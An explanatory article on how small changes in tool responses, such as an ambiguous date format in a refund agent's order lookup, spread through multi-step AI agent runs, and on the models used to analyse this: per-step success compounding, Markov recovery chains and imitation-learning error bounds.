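# How small environment changes propagate through multi-step AI agent runs

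## How a tool response shapes the rest of an agent's run

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by using tools. The model produces only text, but some of that text is requests to run a command, search a database or open a web page. A surrounding program, the harness, executes those requests and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and companies use them to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. One job may take a handful of tool calls or several hundred.

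Tool responses rarely stay the same for long. A database may return its columns in a new order, a web page may gain a banner, or a supplier's software update may change the date format. The agent bases each later step on what it has already read, so a small change early in a run could in principle alter everything after it, or its effect could fade within a step or two.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. Each new prompt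 begins with the entire previous one, so the prompt grows with each query.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early and influential version of this pattern, wrote the same thing compactly. With $o$ for a tool response and $a$ for an action, the context at step $t$ is

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The past affects the model's choice only through $c_t$. If $o_3$ differs by one character, then so do $c_3$, $c_4$ and every context after them. The model computes the probabilities of each new token from all the text before it, which is why, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, explain, a single differing token shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. The shift may be minute. An action that had a probability of 99.9% and now has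 99.8% will almost always happen anyway.

That is the text route: the altered response stays in the prompt, and so does whatever the model wrote in reaction to it. There is also a route through the outside world. Yao and colleagues distinguish thoughts, which only add to the context, from actions that can affect the environment. With $s$ for the state of the environment, each step updates two things:

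$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

The next response $o_{t+1}$ depends on the environment state $s_{t+1}$. When an agent acts on a misleading response, it changes the environment, and later responses accurately describe the changed environment. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) gives the example of an outdated policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules forbid. Correcting the document afterwards does not reverse the refund.

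The two routes also differ in how long they last. A payment or an edited file remains after the run ends, while text disappears when the run ends and sometimes earlier. For example, when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces its history with a shorter list of items. A raw date could drop out at that point while the conclusion the agent drew from it survives.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a disturbance that begins only in the text an agent reads. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment that it navigates by typing commands. At a chosen moment, the harness shows the agent the observation from two actions earlier without changing the simulated house. At first, the error exists only in what the agent has read, but once the agent goes to the wrong cupboard because of it, the state of the house differs too.

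### One date, read two ways

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop on 20 April 2026 to refund a jacket bought on 3 April. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. Its agent normally reads the refund policy, looks up the order, issues the refund and tells the customer. The order tool used to return the purchase date as "2026-04-03", but since a software update it has returned "03/04/2026", with the day first.

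The tool response is still correct, but its date is now ambiguous. If the agent reads the date as 3 April, the purchase is 17 days old and inside the window, but if it reads the date the American way, as 4 March, the purchase is 47 days old and outside the window.

Suppose the agent notices the ambiguity and opens the emailed receipt, which has "3 April 2026" written out. It then issues the refund. The run has one extra step but otherwise matches the ordinary run, so the change has no lasting effect.

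The agent might instead look up the order again and get the same string, search the customer's old emails, ask the customer for the date, and reread the policy before issuing the refund. The customer receives the same amount, but the run takes eight steps instead of four.

The model may instead take the date as 4 March without comment, write that the purchase is 47 days old, close the case and tell the customer. The error is then in both the conversation and the case record. If the customer objects in the same conversation, the model reads its own statement about 47 days alongside the original date string. If the customer writes again a week later, a new run starts with an empty context, looks up the case and finds it closed as out of time.

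The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are identical in all three continuations, so the model has not learned or deteriorated between them. Given the new date string, it assigns some probability to opening the receipt, some to the long detour and some to the refusal, and each run samples from those probabilities.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a similar change in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They rewrote dates from year-month-day order into American or compact form in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation whose tasks include refunds. They class such edits, along with reordered fields and renamed parameters, as preserving meaning. But in the refund case, "03/04/2026" preserves the meaning only for a reader who knows which date convention the shop uses.

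### The path and the result

The receipt check and the detour both depart from the ordinary run but still end in the right refund, so they show path divergence without an outcome flip. The refusal shows path divergence with an outcome flip, since a run that would have succeeded now fails. Path divergence and outcome flips need separate measurements because how far a run diverges does not predict whether its outcome flips.

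*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) measures path divergence by reducing each run to a sequence of events (which tool ran, whether it succeeded, which agent took over) and ignoring the wording. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. A score of 0 means the paths are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. In the refund example, the receipt check inserts one step, making five in total, and scores 1/5, or 0.2. The detour inserts four steps, making eight in total, and scores 4/8, or 0.5. The refusal replaces one of the four original steps, "issue the refund", with "close the case" and scores 1/4, or 0.25. By this measure, the refusal is closer to the ordinary run than the detour is, even though the refusal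 is the only failure.

Their experiment found the same looseness across 614 pairs of clean and corrupted runs, with three language models. They took 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and corrupted what a team of agents extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or blurring an image. The results were as follows.

| | Same result as the clean run | Different result |
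|---|---|---|
| Same path | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different path | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one pair of runs, stray symbols in a spreadsheet increased the number of steps from three to nine but didn't change the answer. In another, a watermark on an image didn't change the sequence of steps, but the final list of fractions was missing entries. The refund agent could also get the result wrong without any change in its steps. If the shop accepted late returns with a deduction, an agent that misread the date would take the usual four steps and refund the wrong amount.

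Detours that kept the result used a median of 1.5 times the tokens of the clean run, while the quiet failures used about as many as the clean run. A run's length and token use are therefore weak evidence of whether its answer is right. Mazhar and colleagues caution that the exact shares are specific to this team of agents. They also compare each result with the clean run's result, which is a looser test than checking whether a success became a failure.

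Most benchmarks record only the result. τ-bench, for instance, compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one, so a refund that takes eight steps would score the same as one that takes four. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether repeated runs contain the same mix of actions and, separately, whether those actions occur in the same order.

### One-off and standing changes

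In the refund example, the tool returns the new format on every call, which makes it a standing change. A one-off change affects a single response. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for testing one-off changes. It records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent from the recordings with only one response altered. The agent gets the recorded responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once its calls differ, the new ones go to the live tools.

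After a one-off glitch, the refund agent could recover by looking up the order again and reading "2026-04-03". Under a standing change, the second lookup returns the same ambiguous string, so the agent has to find its evidence elsewhere. But a standing change also leaves more clues. If the same customer has another order dated "25/03/2026", the day must come first, because there is no 25th month.

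A standing change also affects many cases but alters the outcome of only a few. Suppose the agent reads dates month-first whenever it can. On 20 April, purchases from 1, 2 and 3 April would look like purchases from 4 January, 4 February and 4 March, and those customers would lose their refunds. Customers who actually bought on those three earlier dates would get refunds they were not due. Purchases from 5 to 12 April would appear to be in the future, which ought to raise suspicion, and dates from the 13th of any month onwards can be read only one way. So a change to every order in the database silently reverses the refund decision for only six purchase dates in 2026.

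Changes differ in duration, and also in whether they affect a response's form, content or truth. Writing 3 April as "03/04/2026" changes the form. Leaving out the purchase date, or adding the dates of five unrelated orders, changes the content. The agent then has less information to use or more to sort through, but every statement it receives is true. Returning "2026-03-04" for a jacket bought on 3 April makes the response false. AgentPerturb similarly divides changes to whatever the agent receives into missing, redundant and incorrect information, and AgentCheck's faults range from renamed fields to fabricated claims.

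An agent can introduce a falsehood that was not in the tool response. In one AgentCheck scenario, the agent asks for India's current population and gets the 2011 census figure, labeled with its year. The response is accurate, but the agent would make a false claim by reporting the figure as current. The refund agent makes the same kind of error when it turns the slashed date into "47 days". After either error, the context contains a false statement in the agent's own words that no tool returned.

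### Why changed runs need unchanged ones beside them

If an agent grants a refund in one run with the old date format and refuses it in one run with the new format, the format change may not have caused the refusal. The agent samples its actions from probabilities, so it might have refused with the old format too. Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, does not solve this. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed at temperature zero, and Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

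Counting every changed outcome as an effect of the new format can greatly overstate that effect. Suppose the agent refunds correctly in 90% of runs with the old format and 75% with the new one. If each of many such cases gets one run in each format, the two runs will disagree in 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of cases. But two runs with the old format would already disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The correct measure of the effect is the 15-point fall in the success rate, which equals the share of cases that change from success to failure (22.5%) minus the share that change from failure to success (7.5%).

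Mazhar and colleagues measured how much runs vary by chance by repeating clean runs five times on 20 of the tasks. At least half of the pairs of clean runs followed identical paths, compared with roughly a fifth of the corrupted pairs. Chance could therefore explain some of the path changes in the corrupted runs, but not all of them.

A control run can start from the beginning or from the moment of the change, and the second option is more exact because both branches share the same history. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, worked this out for a neighbouring problem: whether replacing one bad action rescues a failed run. Their agents staff the simulated back office of a retailer, where refunds are irreversible and some delivery dates appear in handwriting, day first. The software restores the office to its state just before step $t$, substitutes a new action $a'$ and lets the same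 agent continue five times. It then does all of this again with the agent's original action $a_t$, a control that Canale and Soulis call a paired placebo. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the effect is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

The second term accounts for the agent's chance of recovering unaided, any effect of the restart itself, and random variation from sampling. The same subtraction works for a harmful change, with an altered tool response in place of the new action.

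Five continuations per branch are enough only when averaged over many cases. With five runs per branch, the 15-point fall in the invented refund example would have a standard error of about 24 points, too large to distinguish the fall from noise. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a larger test for coding agents, which has yet to be run, with 50 disturbed and 50 clean runs on each of 50 tasks for every type of disturbance. With 50 runs per branch, the standard error in the refund example would drop to about 7.5 points, and the fall would be about two standard errors from zero.

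## What per-step success rates imply for long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the run, the agent has to get all 100 right. The chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. In general, with $p$ for the chance of getting one step right and $n$ for the number of steps,

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

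The completion rate is very sensitive to $p$. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes all 100 steps 90% of the time, while one that gets 95% right does so only 0.6% of the time. A small change in the environment can lower $p$ for one step or for many, so the formula also gives a first estimate of how much such a change reduces the completion rate.

### How long a task the agent can finish

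Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how many steps $H$ a model can complete with a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has even odds ($s = 0.5$) of completing a task of about 69 steps if it succeeds at 99% of steps, or 693 steps at 99.9%. When $p$ is close to 1, the even-odds length is roughly $\ln 2/(1-p)$, so an agent with a tenth of the per-step error rate can do tasks about ten times as long. People usually want better than even odds, and for 90% success the lengths fall to about 10 and 105 steps.

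Sinha and colleagues drew an encouraging conclusion: gains in step accuracy that look trivial on a short test can make much longer tasks possible. The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose a standing change, such as a new date format, costs 0.1 percentage points on every step. An agent at 99% drops from 69 steps to 63, but an agent at 99.9% drops from 693 to 346. (In practice, the same change would probably cost the better agent less than 0.1 points.)

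The formula can also be used to estimate error rate from task length. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If each word counts as a step, those lengths imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. These rates count only uncorrected errors, because a model that reasons before answering can catch some of its mistakes.

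### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at Meta, had applied the formula to tokens to argue that language models were a dead end. Sinha and colleagues cite his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. If every token has a chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially with length. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a later version of the slide, which adds the condition "assuming independence of errors".

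Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda calculates that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, or a few sentences. Models often write correct answers many times that length, so either the error rate is far below 1% or many wrong tokens do no lasting damage. An agent has an extra chance to recover, because its next tool response may contradict the mistake.

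### What the formula assumes

Using $p^n$ means assuming that all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, the agent never repairs an error, and the task needs every step.

Some steps in a task are often much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces along a line. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes 168 moves. The model made each move in a separate call and saw only the current board, so it could not repair an earlier error. Most moves had error rates near zero, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few, and it never completed the puzzle at that size.

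When steps have different success rates, the chance of completing the task is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, and using the average rate for every step overestimates it. For example, if 167 steps are certain to succeed and one succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 99.5%. Putting that average into $p^n$ predicts a 41% chance of success, but the true chance is 10%.

The puzzle also shows errors that aren't independent. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. This raised o4-mini's completion rate to only 16%, because the model kept making the same mistake on the hard moves. In another version, when the samples disagreed on a move, the model worked out eight moves at a time and the software pooled the overlapping predictions. This raised the rate to 56%.

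Dependence between errors can also make $p^n$ too pessimistic. Suppose the refund agent has a 10% chance of misreading slashed dates as month-first, and it keeps the same reading for the whole run. If it looks up five dates, it gets all five right 90% of the time. The formula treats the five lookups as independent and gives 0.9⁵, or 59%. Dependence can make the formula too optimistic as well. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls during a run, partly because models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones.

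*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. At 99% success per step, the formula gives 82% for 20 steps and 45% for 80. If most of the extra steps are retries that could fail without making the task fail, 45% is much too low. The right $n$ is the number of steps that must succeed, which is hard to determine from a log.

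### One weakened step or a hundred

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, which gives it a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If one altered tool response lowers the success rate on a single step to 90%, the chance of completing the task falls to 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.9, or 33%. If a lasting change instead lowers the rate on every step by one point, to 98%, the chance falls much further, to 13%. Lowering the rate on every step by just 0.1 points, to 98.9%, would reduce the chance about as much as lowering it to 90% on a single step.

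Under this formula, a one-off change that lowers one step's success rate from $p$ to $p'$ multiplies the run's chance of success by $p'/p$, here 0.91, regardless of the step's position or the run's length. The effect neither grows nor fades over later steps. A standing change lowers the rate at every step and multiplies the chance of success by $(p'/p)^n$, so its effect grows with the number of steps, $n$. Going from 99% to 98% per step removes about a tenth of the successes in a 10-step run and nearly two thirds in a 100-step run.

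Many standing changes affect only some steps. If 5 of the 100 steps involve dates and the success rate on each of those falls to 90%, the success rate for the whole task drops to 23%.

### Adding recovery

The refund agent that opened the emailed receipt did something $p^n$ leaves out: it ran into trouble and got out again. A simple model with recovery puts a run in one of two conditions, on course or off course. At each step, a run that is on course goes off with chance $e$, and a run that is off course returns with chance $r$. This is a Markov chain, which means that the chances for the next step depend only on the current condition and not on how the run got there. If $x_t$ is the chance of being off course after step $t$, then

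$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + e\,(1-x_t) = e + (1-e-r)\,x_t$$

Now take a second run that has suffered one disturbance, and call its chance of being off course $x'_t$. Both runs follow the same equation from then on, so subtracting one from the other removes the lone $e$:

$$x'_{t+1} - x_{t+1} = (1-e-r)\,(x'_t - x_t)$$

Each step multiplies the effect of the disturbance by $1-e-r$, which is 0.79 when $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$. About half of the effect is left after three steps, and about 9% after ten. Without recovery ($r = 0$), the factor would be 0.99, and about 90% would be left after ten steps.

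In this model, the chance of being off course settles at $e/(e+r)$, or 4.8%, however long the run continues. The timing of a disturbance now matters. Weakening the last step from 99% to 90% lowers the chance of finishing on course from 95% to 87%. If ten more steps follow the weakened one, the chance is 94%, and a weak step in the middle of a 100-step run makes no visible difference.

That is too forgiving for agents that can send money or delete files. So let each off-course step also have a chance $q$ of causing permanent failure. An off-course run then keeps going until it either returns or fails for good, and the share of errors that become permanent is about

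$$\frac{q}{r+q}$$

With $q = 0.05$, that is one error in five. Each step therefore carries a risk of about 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, of starting an error that ends in permanent failure, and success over 100 steps is about 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. (An exact calculation has 80% of runs on course after step 100, 17% permanently failed and 3% off course but still able to recover. Most of that last group would return if the run went on.)

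The table compares the three models by the chance that a run is on course after 100 steps. The single weakened step is step 50.

| | No change | One step weakened from 99% to 90% | Every step weakened from 99% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery ($p^n$) | 37% | 33% | 13% |
| Recovery, no permanent failure | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Recovery and permanent failure | 80% | 78% | 64% |

Recovery makes the single weak step almost harmless in both of the lower rows. It offers less protection against the standing change when some errors are permanent, because the agent keeps making new errors and cannot recover from a fifth of them.

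When the model includes permanent failure, the success rate again falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. It reaches 50% at about 350 steps, compared with 69 without recovery. Miranda likewise argues that recovery changes the exponent when a language model is paired with a program that checks its output. LeCun's formula would fit such a system if $e$ counted only the errors that become permanent. With these invented numbers, counting every visible error would overstate $e$ by a factor of five.

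### What one would have to measure

In the $p^n$ model, $n$ is the number of required steps and $p$ is the chance of getting each one right when every earlier step was right. Estimating $p$ precisely takes a lot of data, even under ideal conditions. If an evaluator observes 10 errors in 1,000 steps, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 1.6%. The predicted success rate over 100 steps then ranges from 67% to 20%.

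Estimating the parameters of the models with recovery also requires someone to judge, at every step, whether the run is on course. The estimate of $e$ comes from the steps that begin on course, and the estimates of $r$ and $q$ come from those that begin off course. Permanent failure is especially hard to see in a log. The most direct test is to rerun the task several times from the moment in question, as in ReplayRCA. If none of the reruns succeeds, the original run had probably already failed permanently by that point.

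*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents recover from errors without help. Two language models marked errors and recoveries in 1,259 logged runs, and three researchers checked every label. In the runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors, with a median recovery time of two steps. On web tasks, they recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors, with a median of three steps.

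The OSWorld figure can't be read as $r/(r+q) = 0.55$, because an error with no recovery in the log may not be permanent. The run may have ended before the agent could recover, or the error may not have mattered. Across both sets of tasks, agents completed 20.6% of the runs in which they recovered from none of their errors. They also failed 40% of the runs in which they recovered from all of them, so an agent with no open errors is not necessarily on course to succeed.

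The recovery times also don't fit a constant $r$ and $q$. If agents had the same chance of getting back on course at every step, a median recovery time of two steps would put that chance between 29% and 50%. Even at 29%, the longest of the 600 OSWorld recoveries that Duan and colleagues timed should have taken around 20 steps, but it took 78. Agents seem to fix most recoverable errors quickly and a few very slowly, and for those few, a disturbance would fade much more slowly than the factor of 0.79 per step implies.

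Failed runs alone aren't enough to estimate $r$. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found no case in which a response removed the faulty state. This helps show how failures unfold, but the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded.

### Fitting a chain to traces

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) automate the estimation with software called TraceToChain. It groups the steps of many runs into clusters, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and treats each cluster as a state. It then counts how often one state follows another and adds a small constant to each count, so that a transition missing from the sample doesn't get a probability of zero. Each run ends in one of two further states, success or failure.

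Put the chances of moving between working states in a matrix $Q$, and the chances of stepping from each of them straight to success in a vector $R_\oplus$. With $u$ marking the state in which the run starts, the chance of eventual success is

$$R_\infty = u^\top N R_\oplus, \qquad N = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

Each entry of $N$ is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another. If an environment change alters the transitions by a small amount $\varepsilon\Delta$, the probability of success changes by approximately $\varepsilon\, u^\top N \Delta N R_\oplus$. This is the expected number of visits to the affected state, times the share of those visits that now lead somewhere else, times the difference in the chance of eventual success between the new destination and the old. Suppose an agent looks up an order three times per run, and a format change diverts 5% of those lookups from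 a state with a 90% chance of eventual success to one with 60%. The estimated drop in the success rate is 3 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 4.5 percentage points. Tran-Truong and Le recommend using this calculation to decide which changes are worth testing in practice.

Before anyone relies on the chain, the software runs two checks. The first compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs. The second tests whether a chain in which the next state depends on the last two states would describe the data better. The second check proved essential in a test on 15 sets of artificial runs with that longer memory, where it rejected all 15 and the first check rejected none.

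Tran-Truong and Le also tested whether a chain fitted to one half of a dataset predicts the other half. Across seven datasets of 400 runs each, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But these runs were artificial too, generated from known Markov chains with some noise added, so the test shows that the software can recover a chain where one exists. Tran-Truong and Le say it doesn't prove that real agent runs behave like Markov chains, and they leave runs from τ-bench and the coding benchmark SWE-bench to future work.

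Real runs may be harder to fit because the clusters describe what the agent is doing, not whether it is right. A refund agent that has misread the date calls the same tools as one that has read it correctly, so both would be assigned to the same state despite very different chances of success. As a next step, Tran-Truong and Le suggest hidden Markov models, which allow for conditions that the log doesn't show. Rare states are also hard to estimate. In one of their fitted chains, the chance of going straight from a retry to success was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Retries help determine how quickly an agent recovers, but a reliable agent produces few of them to count.

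## Mathematical models of when small disturbances grow or fade

The recovery model in the previous section predicts that disturbances fade because it assumes an off-course run has a fixed chance of returning at each step. Other theories of how early deviations affect later steps reach different conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from what they assume about recovery. Research on imitation learning produced a well-known worst case in which losses grow with the square of the run's length. A 2026 analysis of tool-using agents rules out runaway growth, while chaos theory describes gaps that grow exponentially.

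### Learning from a teacher's runs

In imitation learning, a program learns to imitate an expert from recordings of the expert's runs. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. After a mistake, the program may face situations that no recording covers, where it is more likely to err again. For instance, a refund agent trained only on flawless cases has no example of what to do after giving a customer the wrong date. Researchers call this mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the program faces covariate shift.

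Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Suppose the learner departs from the teacher's choice with chance $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the teacher's own runs, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the teacher,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

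One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, so the chance of making one is at most $\varepsilon T$. The other arises because, in the worst case, the learner never recovers and incurs the full cost of every remaining step. Doubling the run length therefore quadruples the limit. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step.

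Losses can grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The same formula describes a program that copies a yes-or-no value from step to step and flips it by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. A flipped value stays wrong until another mistake flips it back, so this is the recovery model with a return rate equal to the error rate. At $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the program gets on average about 0.5 values wrong in 10 steps and about 29 in 100 steps. If it received the correct previous value each time, it would average 0.1 wrong in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

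Ross and colleagues then replaced the worst case with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

The proof starts with a run made entirely by the teacher and hands the learner one more step at a time, starting with the first, until the learner controls the whole run. Each handover affects the cost only when the learner and the teacher disagree on that step's action, and then it adds at most $u$. With $T$ handovers and an average chance of disagreement of $\varepsilon$, the expected extra cost is at most $T\varepsilon u$, which is 0.3 for $u$ = 3, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% and 100 steps.

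In this second bound, however, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes, and it may be much higher than the error rate on the teacher's runs. The number $u$ measures only whether a competent agent could still rescue the run. When the refund agent has misread a date but not yet acted, a competent agent could correct the mistake by opening the receipt, so $u$ is a step or two. Once the agent has paid out money it can't reclaim, $u$ is the full penalty for that failure. If $u$ is as large as $T$, the bound is $\varepsilon T^2$ again.

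Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to reduce errors in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner performs the task, the teacher marks what the teacher would have done in each of those situations, and the learner trains on these new examples together with the earlier ones. Repeating this teaches the learner what to do after its own mistakes.

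### Why longer runs need not mean larger losses

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can avoid the $T^2$ growth without corrections from a teacher. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. This is also the standard loss for training language models.

Instead of adding up errors step by step, they considered the chance $\rho$ that the learner and the teacher disagree anywhere in a run. If a run can score at most $R$ points, the learner's expected score is at most $R\rho$ below the teacher's. It makes no difference whose runs one uses to measure $\rho$, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Now let $J$ stand for expected score, $n$ for the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ for the number of candidate policies. If the teacher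 is one of the candidates and always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, $T$. On a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1, and longer tasks require no more recordings. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, the number of candidates would grow with the length of the run. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with the length of the run.

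The bound allows for a single disagreement that loses all $R$ points, so it doesn't rely on recovery. It avoids the $T^2$ because enough training makes any disagreement rare. That offers little protection against a change in the environment, because the result applies only to a learner working in the environment where the teacher made the recordings. If the order tool switches its date format after training, the recordings no longer limit how often the agent goes wrong.

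The other conditions can fail too. When the teacher's choices are partly random and every step earns points, the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined learners that cannot represent the teacher exactly, which is probably the usual case when a small language model imitates a large one. With next-token prediction, the gap between the trained learner and the best one its design allows can grow with the length of the sequence. They found a more robust version of next-token prediction that limits this growth to roughly linear, and proved that no objective of this type can do better.

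### What happens when a stronger agent takes over

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for covariate shift in coding agents. The learners were models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had trained on runs by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers collected 50 runs per model on 10 coding problems and turned the full history at each turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They measured how far the learners' embeddings were from the teacher's.

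The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together, so random variation can't explain the gap. But the distance measures how far the learner's path diverges from the teacher's, so it would also grow if the learner fixed a bug by an unusual route.

Lauffer and colleagues also carried out the handover that defines $u$. They let a learner begin a task and, at a random turn up to the 30th, gave the run to the teacher with its history intact. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the teacher found and fixed it. With the 32-billion-parameter learner, 62.3% of the mixed runs solved the problem, compared with 36% when the learner worked alone. So the teacher could still succeed in many runs that the weaker learner had started. Calculating $u$ would also require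 the teacher's success rate when it works alone on the same problems from the first turn, which these figures don't include.

The teacher's half of these mixed runs was also useful for training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a learner trained on a mixture of corrections and complete teacher runs solved 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for one trained on a similar number of complete teacher runs alone. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a variant that mixes learner and teacher turns within a run and trains the learner on the teacher's choices, which improved software agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Recovery is therefore partly a trainable skill, so the return rate in the recovery model will differ between agents in the same environment.

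### A limit on accumulated distortion

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, approached the problem without a teacher. They score each response in a chain of tool calls for its distance from the facts it should contain:

$$\Delta_t = (1-w)\,d_{\text{facts}} + w\,d_{\text{meaning}}$$

The first distance is the share of facts that don't match, counting missing and extra ones. The second compares embeddings, and the weight $w$ sets the balance between the two. Each score lies between 0 (faithful) and 1 (completely distorted). The cumulative distortion after $T$ calls is the sum $D(T) = \Delta_1 + \cdots + \Delta_T$.

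Their main assumption is that influence fades. A response passes a fraction $\beta$ of its influence to the next step, and each response directly affects at most $B$ later queries. If $\beta B < 1$, the influence shrinks geometrically. More precisely, when two runs first differ at some step, the difference between their later scores starts at no more than a constant $\alpha \le 1$ and shrinks by a factor of $\beta B$ at each further step. The later differences therefore add up to at most

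$$C = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta B}$$

Now imagine forecasting the final value of $D(T)$ and updating the forecast after every call. One new response can move the forecast by at most $1 + C$. A standard inequality for sequences of bounded updates then shows that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$D(T) \le \mathbb{E}[D(T)] + (1+C)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The total may grow in proportion to $T$, but an unlucky run exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. Fan and colleagues conclude that this rules out exponential failure.

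The prediction was tested on two small language models, with 50 chains of 10 calls for each. The average total was 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, or about 0.5 per call. In chains of 60 calls, the totals were 31.85 and 30.37, still about 0.5 per call.

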